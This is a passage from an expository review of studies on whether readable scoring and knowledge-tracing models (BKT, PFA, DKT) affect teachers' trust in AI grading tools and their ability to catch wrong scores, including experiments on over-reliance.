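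That is good evidence for letting teachers adjust scores, but weaker evidence for readable rules. Almost any classroom scoring tool, including a black box, could let the teacher overwrite the final mark. Teachers who can already do that may not be much more willing to use the tool if they can also change a label.

A readable rule lets a teacher correct a score more precisely and gives a reason for the new score. Participants in the forecasting studies adjusted only the algorithm's final answer, so their choices do not show whether people value this more detailed control.

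It is also a little worrying that slight adjustments were enough. If a little control makes people comfortable with an algorithm, a teacher might change a few scores, feel in charge of the tool, and pay less attention to the other scores. Calibrated reliance depends on whether the teacher corrects the right scores, and being willing to use an adjustable tool does not guarantee that.

### Justifying the score to a student or parent

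A readable rule could also make it less risky for teachers to rely on a tool whose grades they have to answer for. If a parent asks why an answer got a 1, the teacher can point to the missing idea, show where it belonged in the answer and explain how including it would have changed the score.

Most of the evidence comes from students. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a study of junior high school students, explaining the score made a grading decision seem fairer whether a teacher or an AI had made it, though the improvement was larger for teachers' decisions. The students accepted teachers' decisions more readily than the AI's, and this difference remained when the score was explained.

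This suggests that an explanation will probably work better if it comes from the teacher rather than the software. A readable rule helps because the teacher can check the reason before giving it to the student and drop it if it is wrong. With a black box, the teacher can still write a justification after reading the answer, but it may have nothing to do with how the tool reached the score.

An explanation that satisfies the teacher may also need rewording for the student. *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (2024) draws on four studies of software that recommends exercises. Explaining why the software had recommended an exercise could help teachers but did not always meet young learners' needs. A student who got a 1 on the panda question may care less about the total of 2.3 than about what to write next time. The teacher can work that out from the weights,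 but the arithmetic alone will not make it clear to the student.

These findings make it plausible that teachers value a rule they can defend. They do not show that teachers trust a tool more when they can defend its rule, because the researchers asked students how they felt about a score and did not ask teachers how they felt about defending one.

### When a rule looks too crude

Understanding a rule may make a teacher trust it less. A teacher who expects advanced software and finds that the score is a sum of fifteen numbers may wonder whether the software can judge an argument. If the calculation stays hidden, the teacher can keep imagining it is more sophisticated than it is.

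Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) described a reaction to personnel decisions that they called algorithmic reductionism. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, they found that people saw an algorithm's decision as less fair than an identical decision by a person. People assumed that the algorithm had reduced them to a few numbers and ignored their circumstances and less measurable qualities. The study was about employees, but teachers make similar complaints about automated grading.

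At the end of their 2026 experiment, Goulas and colleagues invited the participating Greek teachers to comment. Of the comments that expressed reservations about AI grading, three in four concerned moral or ethical blind spots and one in four concerned technical limits. The main moral or ethical concern was that AI can't take into account a student's circumstances, such as illness, learning difficulties or family problems. One teacher thought AI was fair and accurate in science but not suited to grading the humanities.

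A readable rule cannot resolve the complaint that scores leave out students' circumstances, and it may strengthen it. A teacher can see that a list of ideas about pandas and pythons has no entry for a student who missed the lesson through illness. A black box might leave out the illness too, but the teacher could not confirm this by reading it. How much the omission matters depends on what the score is for. If it only records which ideas an answer contains, the teacher can consider the illness separately when deciding the grade.

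Sometimes the teacher will be right that the rule is too simple. The panda model, for instance, probably gives no credit for connecting two ideas, and a teacher who notices this has good reason to trust it less on questions that ask for reasoning. The teacher might still trust a black box with the same weakness, because they would have to compare many scored answers to find it.

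## Do teachers trust simple models more than complex ones?

Teachers could trust a simple model more than a complex one because they can follow it, or less because they can see how little it takes into account. Education researchers have run only a few direct comparisons, with conflicting results. Most used knowledge tracing, which estimates what a student has mastered from their past right and wrong answers. Knowledge tracing and automated scoring both give teachers a number to act on, but teachers can check a score by reading the student's answer, while nobody can observe mastery directly. Teachers may therefore judge a knowledge-tracing model more by its interface and its developers' description than by its results.

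### How the models estimate mastery

The simplest method is to count correct answers. Under a rule called "three right in a row", a student is considered to have learned fractions after answering three fraction questions correctly in a row. The learning platforms ASSISTments and Khan Academy have both used rules like this.

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) keeps a running probability that the student has mastered a skill. It allows for students who guess correctly without having the skill and for students who have it but slip. Let $p$ be the current probability of mastery, $g$ the chance of a lucky guess and $s$ the chance of a slip. After a right answer, the revised probability is

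$$q = \frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + g\,(1-p)}$$

and after a wrong answer it is

$$q = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-g)\,(1-p)}$$

The student may also learn from doing the task. If the chance of that is $\ell$, the probability of mastery before the next task is $q + \ell(1-q)$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimated probability that a student knows a skill starts at 0.40, and that the chance of a guess is 0.2, a slip 0.1 and learning 0.15. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the chance of learning raises it to about 0.79. A wrong answer would have lowered it to about 0.22. A second right answer raises it to just over 0.95. If the platform treats 95% as mastery, the student now moves on under BKT but needs one more right answer under the counting rule.

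Performance factors analysis (PFA) resembles the scoring model in the panda example. It starts from an initial level for the skill, adds a fixed amount for each past success and another for each past failure, and converts the total into a chance of getting the next task right. If the initial level is 0, each success adds 0.3, and each failure adds 0.1, then a student with four successes and two failures has a total of 1.4, which converts to a chance of about 80%.

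Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) is a black-box model that uses a student's record to predict their chance of success on each available task. Its recurrent neural network updates a long list of internal numbers after every answer and bases its predictions on them. None of these numbers represents a skill, so the model gives teachers no estimate of mastery.

### Twelve teachers, with and without a graph

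In *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*, Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025) compared BKT, PFA and DKT. They call the first two interpretable because both explicitly estimate a student's ability in each skill. Both calculations are also short enough for a patient person to repeat.

Twelve university teachers, each with at least six months' experience, taught nine simulated students, three with each model. The teachers did not know which model they were using, and the order of the models varied between teachers. The "students" were camels learning to travel in space, a subject Khalid and colleagues chose so that no teacher could draw on prior knowledge. For each camel, the teacher repeatedly picked one of four tasks and decided when to stop. Two tasks trained one skill each, and the other two trained both.

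The screen showed which skills each task trained, the camel's past successes and failures, and the model's predicted chance of success on each task. It also graphed the camel's estimated ability for BKT and PFA, but not for DKT, which doesn't produce that estimate.

After working with each model, the teachers filled in two questionnaires. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, they gave BKT and PFA about 60 points each and DKT about 50. On a questionnaire about trust in automated systems, they rated BKT 0.84 standard deviations above DKT on the part about understanding the system. They rated PFA above DKT on both parts of the questionnaire, by 0.43 and 0.81 standard deviations. Because only twelve teachers took part, the true differences could be much smaller or larger.

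Khalid and colleagues conclude that teachers trusted the interpretable models more. Their results support this better for PFA than for BKT. On the trust questionnaire, BKT's only significant advantage was that teachers felt they understood it.

The higher ratings did not lead to better teaching. Khalid and colleagues had first let a computer choose the tasks that each model predicted would help most. The simulated students typically mastered both skills after six tasks with BKT or PFA, but needed fourteen with DKT. With DKT, the teaching also ended too early in 24% of cases and, in most of the others, continued to the 30-task limit. A teacher who simply followed DKT should therefore have done badly.

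The human teachers did well with DKT. Their students reached mastery after a median of seven tasks with DKT or PFA and eight with BKT. Teachers stopped too early in 16% of BKT sessions, 5% of PFA sessions and 3% of DKT sessions. With 36 sessions per model, those percentages represent only about six, two and one sessions.

The evidence that students learned more slowly with BKT than with DKT is weak. Khalid and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.047 from a one-sided test, which counts differences in only one direction, but they had predicted the opposite direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09. The safer conclusion is that the models teachers rated more highly did not help them teach faster.

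One reason is that teachers using DKT more often picked the harder of the two tasks that trained both skills, which was the best choice in this simulation. The screen did not recommend this task, so they probably relied on the list of tasks and skills. With BKT and PFA, they chose more tasks that trained a single skill. Khalid and colleagues suggest that the graphs may have overloaded the teachers, although the teachers found those screens easier to use. The teachers may also have misread the graphs or trusted them too much. Too much trust would explain why they stopped early with BKT, whose graph tended to overestimate mastery.

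The experiment is a better test of the graph than of simplicity, because the teachers never saw how any of the models worked. They saw a screen with a graph or a screen without one, and the screen without a graph gave them less information. If a company added a graph of predicted success to DKT, the ratings might rise even though the model would be no easier to understand.

The models also differed in accuracy. PFA correctly predicted 81% of answers from simulated students held back for testing, compared with 72% for DKT and 70% for BKT. Other researchers have found that DKT's predictions can swing sharply from one answer to the next, and teachers who noticed this might have distrusted the numbers whether or not there was a graph. PFA was also the only model with an advantage on both parts of the trust questionnaire. BKT, which was about as accurate as DKT, had an advantage only on understanding.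 This pattern could be due to chance in such a small group, but it is consistent with teachers responding partly to accuracy.

### When people prefer the more complex algorithm

In *Effects of Algorithmic Transparency in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Williamson and Kizilcec (2021) compared Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) with a simpler model, three right in a row. They expected people to side with the simpler model and were surprised when people did not. Many platforms had avoided BKT, and the researchers understood informally that the companies were worried that users such as mathematics teachers might not understand it and might lose confidence in the platform.

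Williamson and Kizilcec recruited 170 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined preparing for a university entrance exam with an app that stops giving them questions on a topic once its algorithm estimates they have learned it. The researchers analysed 136 of the responses, leaving out people who had failed comprehension questions or already knew BKT.

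Everyone first read about the counting rule and rated it, then read one of four descriptions of BKT, assigned at random. The shortest was a single sentence explaining that a topic counts as learned once the algorithm estimates a high probability that the student has learned it. The fullest also listed the information used in the estimate and showed a sample student's record, with colours for the estimated probability after each answer.

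Of the 136 people, 105 preferred BKT at least slightly, including 54 who preferred it strongly. The average preference was similar for all four descriptions, so people chose BKT over a rule they could fully understand even when they had read only one vague sentence about how BKT works.

The longer explanations had a modest effect. They raised people's ratings of BKT's accuracy (p = 0.02) and their confidence that the app would prepare them for the test (p = 0.04). Trust also rose, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.08), so the common summary that explaining BKT increased trust in it is slightly overstated. The preference for BKT did not strengthen significantly. The explanations made BKT seem much more sophisticated, but people's ratings of how well they understood it did not change significantly compared with the counting rule.

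Several features of the design favoured BKT. Everyone saw the counting rule first, so BKT may have looked like an improvement on it. Nobody learned how accurate either algorithm was. Standard BKT uses only right and wrong answers, but the longer explanation also mentioned question difficulty, the number of hints and the time taken, which gave readers good reason to expect a better estimate. Williamson and Kizilcec add that many Mechanical Turk workers label data for machine-learning projects, so they may like algorithms more than most people do.

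Some participants sensibly objected to the counting rule. One pointed out that a student might happen to be given three exceptionally easy questions in a row. A student who guesses on true-or-false questions also has a one-in-eight chance of getting any three in a row right. Readers can spot these problems because the rule is easy to understand. BKT also makes mistakes, but readers can't work out what they might be from a one-sentence description.

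The participants were adults pretending to be students, and Williamson and Kizilcec planned to rewrite the scenario so that people took the role of a teacher. They have since studied educators' views with Fath and Heffernan in a paper for the 2025 conference on Learning Analytics and Knowledge. According to its title, educators prefer complex algorithms over simple ones, although platform companies had feared the opposite.

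Educators may prefer a complex algorithm only because they expect it to be more accurate. If so, evidence that a simple one is just as accurate should win many of them over. But if they prefer the complex one even when they know the two are equally accurate, a developer gains little trust by simplifying the model. A preference between two descriptions also does not show how much educators would rely on either algorithm in class.

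### Varying simplicity and accuracy separately

People who compare two algorithms usually have to guess which is more accurate. Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, avoided this problem by varying simplicity and accuracy independently. They showed 1,047 students at German universities a decision tree that predicts whether a student will drop out. A decision tree is a chart of conditions in which each answer leads to another condition or to a prediction. The simple tree had two levels, and the complex one applied up to five rules. A line below the tree gave its accuracy as either 95% or 65%. Each student saw one of the four combinations.

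The students rated the simple tree higher for being straightforward (about 4.2 against 3.4 on a five-point agreement scale) and the accurate tree higher for accuracy (about 3.3 against 2.8).

The simple tree raised fairness ratings by about a quarter of a point for both the explanation and the outcome. Lünich and Keller call these effects small. Stated accuracy had no detectable effect on either rating, although a tree that is right 65% of the time makes seven times as many mistakes as one that is right 95% of the time.

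If teachers reacted the same way, they might welcome a readable scoring model that was often wrong. But the students, as Lünich and Keller point out, faced no consequences from a wrong prediction, whereas a teacher has to deal with every wrong score. They also suggest that accuracy may matter more to whether a university should use such a system than to whether its predictions seem fair.

The experiment's trust questions were about the students' university, and students answered them before seeing a decision tree, so the experiment did not measure trust in the tree. A student can think a prediction is fair without being willing to depend on it, and vice versa.

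Students who said they understood the tree also gave much higher fairness ratings, and this link was far stronger than the effect of simplicity. Some of the link comes from asking nearly the same question twice. The fairness scale included an item on whether the reasons for the prediction were understandable, and the understanding scale included one on whether the student understood the explanations. Lünich and Keller also did not experimentally vary how well students understood the tree, so the link does not establish that understanding makes a prediction seem fairer.

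Both trees were interpretable, and students generally said they could follow either. The comparison is like one between scoring rules with five and fifteen ideas, so it provides little evidence about how people would react to a neural network.

### Complexity as a sign of competence

People may prefer a complex algorithm because they assume that taking more into account makes it better. One participant in Williamson and Kizilcec's experiment wrote, of a high-stakes exam, "The analytics for such should match the complexities of my learning process." Participants' preference for BKT was closely linked to how accurate they thought it was, how much they trusted it and how confident they were in the app, but less closely to how well they understood it.

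MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, describes similar evidence from a study of employees who decided which products to send to a company's stores. For half of the decisions, the employees received recommendations based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that was harder to interpret. The employees trusted the machine-learning model more.

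The researchers attributed this partly to what they called overconfident troubleshooting. When a recommendation looked wrong, employees tried to work out why, and a readable model made it easy to find something that looked like a mistake. Teachers could likewise reject a correct score from the panda model because one of its weights seems too low, which they couldn't do with a black box because its weights are hidden.

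These employees resemble teachers more than online survey participants do, because they were making decisions in their own field of work. But the complex model also used sixteen weeks of sales and information on promotions and holidays, so they had a good reason to trust it more. The study therefore does not show that people trust a model more just because they cannot understand it.

More complex knowledge tracing models are not reliably more accurate. *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* reports that, on three datasets, models in the same family as PFA were simpler and more accurate than DKT, typically with a small fraction of its parameters. Khalid and colleagues cite earlier work in which models in this family were the most accurate on small datasets and DKT on large ones, and other work in which an extended version of BKT matched DKT. However, Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues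 at Khan Academy write in *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms* that modern deep-learning models make more accurate predictions. Khan Academy is one of the platforms that had earlier chosen a counting rule over BKT.

Teachers who assume that the complex model is better will therefore sometimes be right. Stating each model's accuracy could correct them when they are wrong, but the German students barely reacted to the accuracy figure below the tree. People's own ideas of how a rule could fail, such as three easy questions in a row, may affect their trust more than a percentage does.

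### What seems simple to a teacher

The two results are compatible because BKT was the interpretable model in Khalid and colleagues' experiment and the sophisticated one in Williamson and Kizilcec's. Teachers in the first experiment felt they understood BKT better than a neural network without a graph. In the second, people preferred BKT to a counting rule. People may most trust a model that seems thorough enough to be credible but still displays something they can read. That is only a guess, because the two experiments had different participants, screens and questions. Testing it would require showing the same teachers all three models.

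A model that is simple to researchers can still be obscure to its users. In a talk, Howley noted that BKT has about four parameters and three formulas, yet the people who use systems built on it generally cannot explain it. Howley (2018) interviewed eight instructors for *If an Algorithm Is Openly Accessible, and No One Can Understand It*, and they generally trusted a tool based on BKT without firmly understanding how it worked. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that some teachers trust a model they do not understand. This limits how far the link between understanding and trust in Feldman-Maggor and colleagues' work can be generalized.

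The instructors may have understood what the tool was for, if not how it did its calculations. BKT is built on a single, familiar idea, which Popowski and colleagues think makes an algorithm predictable. It keeps a running estimate of whether the student has learned the skill, much as teachers do. The rule of three right answers in a row is easier to compute, but few teachers would accept that three lucky guesses show mastery. If teachers judge a model more by its idea than by its arithmetic, they could find BKT more reasonable than the counting rule even while finding it more complicated.

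The meaning of the features also affects trust, separately from the length of the calculation. In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, Tang and Bosch compared expert-designed features with automatically generated ones. Students initially trusted the expert-designed features more, and their trust stayed fairly stable in all conditions, so first impressions seem to last. Tang and Bosch suggest that expert-designed features may be closer to how students already think, and warn that this could lead to over-reliance. The participants were students, but the result fits the child-welfare screeners' complaints about obscure features.

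People also differ in how they respond to algorithms. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues asked 1,921 people from 20 countries how much they trusted algorithms with trivial and serious decisions. Explainability did not appear to influence trust. People with more statistical knowledge trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, but more when the stakes were low and the algorithm was familiar. A mathematics teacher and an English teacher might therefore react differently to the same scoring rule, and either might accept it for a weekly quiz but reject it for a final grade.

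### Learners and teachers

Williamson and Kizilcec's participants chose the more complex algorithm, while Khalid and colleagues' teachers favoured the interpretable models. Their different roles may explain part of this disagreement. The participants in the first study imagined studying for their own exam, so they wanted an app that would prepare them well, and they did not have to justify its decisions to anyone. Teachers have to answer to students and parents, so they have more use for a rule they can explain in a sentence.

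But the 2025 paper from Williamson, Kizilcec, Fath and Heffernan reports that educators preferred complex algorithms, so the difference in roles cannot be the whole explanation. The twelve teachers are also a narrow group, all from one research institute and teaching at university level, with relatively little teaching experience on average. Schoolteachers who have marked thousands of answers may judge a tool differently.

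The type of task could matter as much as the type of person. In Williamson and Kizilcec's experiment, people rated algorithms from a description and a sample record, and never saw whether the algorithm was right. Khalid and colleagues' teachers saw whether their camels succeeded on each task, but not the camels' real ability. In both studies, an impressive description or a clear graph could shape trust without much evidence to contradict it. A teacher who marks answers can check each score against the student's own words, so a description or graph should not sustain trust in a poor scoring tool for long, provided the teacher notices the mistakes.

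## Do teachers catch more errors when they can see how a score was reached?

In Khalid and colleagues' study, teachers rated the interpretable models more highly but taught no faster with them, so a model that teachers like may not help them notice its mistakes. To measure how well people catch errors, researchers have to show them wrong scores and see how much of each error remains after their review.

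### A wrong mark with the evidence beside it

In a 2026 experiment by Goulas and colleagues, 1,339 Greek schoolteachers each reviewed one exercise in their own field, which was mathematics, science, Modern Greek or Ancient Greek. They saw which of the five parts of the student's answer were correct and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of the four combinations of version and source, and the teacher then chose a mark.

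The researchers measured how many points each teacher's mark was above or below the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off, and one who added up the list was zero points off.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Difference between the averages | Regression estimate of the AI label's effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
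| Too harsh (8 was fair) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.200 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (2 was fair) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

In the headline result, teachers left 22% more error in a harsh mark when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The 22% is the regression estimate divided by the average error under the colleague label (0.300 / 1.384). The raw averages differ by only 0.200, or about 14%. The regression compares teachers in the same county and field, and adjusts for age, education, experience and usual leniency. Without the personal characteristics, its estimate is 0.264. Random assignment should make the groups similar anyway, so 0.200, 0.264 and 0.300 points are all reasonable estimates of the same effect on a ten-point scale.

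The wrong mark itself seems to have mattered more than the label. Even teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark ended up 1.4 points from the fair one, so nearly half of the three-point error remained. Teachers corrected lenient errors less, leaving about 1.9 points under either label. The paper's claim that they corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" therefore means that the label made no clear difference, not that they corrected them well.

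However, nobody marked the same exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused. Some teachers may have thought that one wrong part out of five was serious enough to deserve a 6. Goulas and colleagues repeated the analysis with the fair marks set one point higher or lower and got similar results. Such differences of opinion also can't explain the effect of the label, since each teacher saw a randomly assigned label.

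The interval for the lenient result runs from −0.627 to 0.412, which includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that teachers also defer to lenient AI marks. However, a combined analysis found that the AI label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

### Distrust without extra checking

After choosing a mark, teachers rated the original grader on qualities such as ability, fairness and responsibility, on a scale from −5 to +5. They rated the AI lower than the colleague, by around two points on most qualities when the original mark was lenient and by less when it was harsh. They were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade in general, averaging −1.03 on the same scale. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still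 accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes a grader look competent. They attribute about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to ratings of the grader's ability and about 47% to ratings of its responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. The competence explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh.

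The AI label could have affected the remaining error through teachers' ratings of the grader's ability only if it changed those ratings and the ratings were related to the error. If the label lowered the ratings, it could have increased the error in this way only if teachers who thought the grader more able left less error, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent grader. The teachers also gave these ratings only after marking. The experiment is good evidence that teachers deferred to the AI, but weak evidence of why they did.

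The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were younger than 51 (0.463 points), had postgraduate degrees (0.442), taught humanities (0.533) or were confident with technology (0.486). Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) emphasises that likely early adopters were the least likely to challenge the AI. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the intervals for some groups overlap.

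Opinions and behaviour also differed in *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), an experiment in which 273 trainee teachers received written feedback on a mathematics learning goal and then revised the goal. The feedback came from an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model, and the trainees had to guess which. They rated the language model's feedback more highly when they thought a person had written it, but how much of the feedback they used depended on its quality, and their guesses made no significant difference. In the Greek experiment, the source did affect what teachers did, possibly because those teachers read an explicit label, while the trainees had only their own, mostly wrong, guesses.

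### What the list could not test

The Greek teachers had everything they needed to correct the mark on the screen. With five parts and a ten-point scale, each correct part was worth two points, so a teacher only had to count the correct parts. The list did not explain how the grader had arrived at 5. Goulas and colleagues varied the label and the direction of the error but showed every teacher the same kind of list, so their experiment can't show whether teachers would have caught more errors if they could see the grader's reasoning. It does show that teachers can have the relevant evidence beside a score and still leave much of the error uncorrected.

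A readable scoring model would make a different kind of mistake, in which a label is wrong. The panda model, for example, might give partial credit for "lots of things" when the student deserved full credit. Its labels always add up to the score, so a teacher would never see four ideas marked as present beside a total that contradicts them. To find the wrong label, the teacher would have to reread the student's answer, which takes more effort than counting ticks.

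Real marking differs from the experiment in other ways too. A teacher may have thirty answers to mark late in the evening, and the right mark may be unclear. Goulas and colleagues think these conditions could lead teachers to rely more on the AI or to judge more independently. The teachers in the experiment also saw only one mark from the supposed AI, so they had no chance to learn how often it was wrong.

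### Seeing the calculation

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments that varied whether people could see a model's calculation. The 3,800 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were lay people rather than teachers. They estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

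Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Some people got a model that used only size and bathrooms, and others got one that used all eight. Both models were weighted sums, like the scoring rule in the panda example. Half of the people could see the weights, and the rest saw a black box. The researchers adjusted the two models to predict the same prices for almost all of the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how each model was presented.

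In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature model's weights predicted its output best, as the researchers had expected. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Everyone would have estimated ordinary apartments more accurately by copying the model.

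The last two apartments were chosen because the model would misprice them. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, at $1.5 million. People who could see the two-feature model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average, and people who couldn't see them moved significantly further from the model's price. On the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who could see the weights also made larger errors than those who couldn't. People who had no model did best on that apartment, although they did worst on the ordinary ones.

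Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had instead expected a visible calculation to help people spot its flaws. They repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case unfamiliar New York prices had confused the first group. The results were much the same.

### Why a clear model might hide its mistakes

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Each person estimated the price of every apartment before seeing any model, and then went through them again with the model's predictions. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the model with a quantity called weight of advice:

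$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the final one and $m$ is the model's prediction. If a teacher first scores an answer 8, sees a suggested score of 5 and settles on 7, the weight of advice is 1/3. A weight of 0 means the teacher ignored the tool's suggestion, and a weight of 1 means the teacher copied it.

Again, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box on ordinary apartments. This time, however, people with clear models were no worse at correcting the overpriced ones. One group saw the black box's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them no more closely than other groups followed the "Model". Experience may explain the difference from the Greek result, since the apartment participants saw many predictions before the first trap, while each Greek teacher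 saw one mark.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the change. One is anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people with a clear model could work out the inflated price, and that price was on the screen when they made their own estimate. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the cramped layout, so they guessed a lower price and had a better starting point. The other explanation is information overload. A display full of weights may distract people from the apartment, so they don't notice that it is odd.

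The fourth experiment distinguished between these explanations. Its 800 participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, so they had no guess to anchor on. People who could see the weights were still worse at correcting the overpriced apartments, so anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain the result. Half of the participants also saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message helped people correct the model, and with it, those who could see the weights did as well as those who could not.

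This fits the overload explanation but does not prove it. The message did not reduce the information on the screen, and it nearly gave away where the problem was. A visible weight might also mislead people by justifying the price. Someone who reads that each bathroom adds $350,000 has a reason to think three bathrooms are worth a great deal. The experiments did not record what people looked at or thought about, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

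Results for the longer of the two clear models give some support to the overload account. People who could see all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate estimates, although the differences in accuracy were small (about 1% of the average price in the first experiment). A scoring tool with fifteen ideas and 45 weights may have the same problem.

Other teams do not seem to have repeated these experiments. All four used online workers, linear models and the same task, and one of the four did not find the effect. Teachers know their subject better than most people know property prices, and a teacher who has seen hundreds of answers about pandas may notice an unusual one without help. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that seeing the calculation helps people catch errors.

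A readable model did help the researchers find errors. They could see that the weight for bathrooms was too large and used it to design apartments that the model would overprice. A test developer or a school's English department could likewise read a scoring rule's weights before anyone uses the tool and write answers that would expose a bad weight. They would have time to look for mistakes, unlike a teacher in the middle of marking.

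### Recognisable features and persuasive reasons

People may also rely more on a model whose features they recognise, whether or not the model is right. Tang and Bosch tested this with 179 American college students, who predicted whether other students had passed or failed. Participants saw five features and made a prediction, then decided whether to accept a black-box model's prediction. Experts had designed some of the features, such as how many of a student's test scores were above the class average, and two software packages had generated the others. Featuretools produced fairly recognisable ones, such as a running count of submitted assignments, while TSFRESH produced statistics such as the trend in mouse clicks over groups of five actions. Participants read plain-English descriptions of all the features. Tang and Bosch chose feature sets that gave the model similar accuracy, between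 70% and 75%.

As well as trusting the expert features more at first, with an average rating of 3.42 out of 5, the students relied on them more:

| Features | Right decisions | Wrong predictions accepted | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-designed | 8.71 | 2.41 | 0.88 |
| Featuretools | 7.89 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| TSFRESH | 6.77 | 1.81 | 3.42 |

Tang and Bosch say these averages are out of 36 rounds, nine of which had wrong predictions. But each row adds up to 12, which suggests that each kind of feature had 12 rounds, three of them with wrong predictions. If so, students accepted about 80% of the wrong predictions and 90% of the right ones with expert features, compared with 60% and 62% for TSFRESH. Recognisable features made students a little better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but mostly made them more willing to accept either. Someone who accepted every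 prediction would have made nine right decisions out of 12, slightly more than the students made with expert features.

Tang and Bosch found that students over-relied more on predictions based on expert features than on those based on machine-generated features. They had predicted the reverse, because people might defer to something that looked sophisticated. Haste does not explain the result, since students spent longer on the expert-based predictions (32 seconds on average, compared with 25 for TSFRESH and 23 for Featuretools). Tang and Bosch suggest that familiar features make people overconfident that they understand the model, so they check less. A teacher might likewise read "Pythons are generalists", recognise a sensible criterion and assume that the model has applied it correctly.

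But these were students judging other students' records, and they could not look up the right answer. A teacher can read an answer and check whether it says that pythons are generalists, so a recognisable feature could help a teacher more than it helped these students.

In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasons had much the same effect as expert features. 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They saw either no AI advice, the verdict of the language model GPT-4 alone, or its verdict with a written reason, highlighted words or both. The AI was wrong on four of every 20 items.

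Seeing a reason for the AI's verdict made the tutors more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, they gave its wrong answer 66% of the time if they saw only the verdict and 75% of the time if they also saw a reason. Without any AI, they were wrong on 52% of those items. When the AI was right, the reason reduced their errors from 21% to 16%. Their overall accuracy was 70% with the verdict alone and 73% with the reason, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Across all the participants, written reasons significantly increased over-reliance but did not significantly improve accuracy. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier research in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their logic closely.

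A language model's written reason for a score is easier to accept than to check. A sum of labels might be easier to check, because each label is a small claim that a teacher can compare with the student's answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work which found that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. By that standard, fifteen labels may be a poor explanation of the score for a three-sentence answer, since a teacher could mark the answer in the time it takes to check them. A short list of labels that points to the relevant words would be more useful.

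### Registered trials

A trial that Goulas and colleagues registered in September 2025 comes closer to testing whether explanations help teachers catch errors. They hoped to recruit 1,500 schoolteachers for a survey of about nine minutes. Some of the suggested grades would be deliberately wrong, and some would come with a brief explanation, consisting of a one-sentence reason with some context about the task or rubric.

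The wrong grades let researchers measure calibrated reliance. If explanations improve it, teachers who see them should accept more of the right grades and fewer of the wrong ones. If explanations mainly persuade, teachers should accept more of both, as the tutors did. The researchers also planned to measure trust and workload, to see whether teachers who feel better informed make better decisions.

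However, the trial gives teachers a one-sentence reason rather than a readable scoring rule, so even a clear result would not show what happens when they can follow the whole calculation. It also adds the context and the reason together, so it would be hard to tell which had an effect. Data collection was due to end in November 2025, but the registry entry, last updated in October 2025, still describes the trial as in development and lists no results.

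A second trial does not test explanations, but its marking task is more realistic. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned for 3,000 teachers to mark a real handwritten script. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third a trained assistant that gives either fair or systematically harsh guidance. They would also vary the student's name to test whether AI advice reduces or increases bias. The trial could show whether teachers defer to a harsh AI when they have no list of which parts are correct. It was due to end in July 2026, and its registry entry has no results either.

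### Designs that make teachers check

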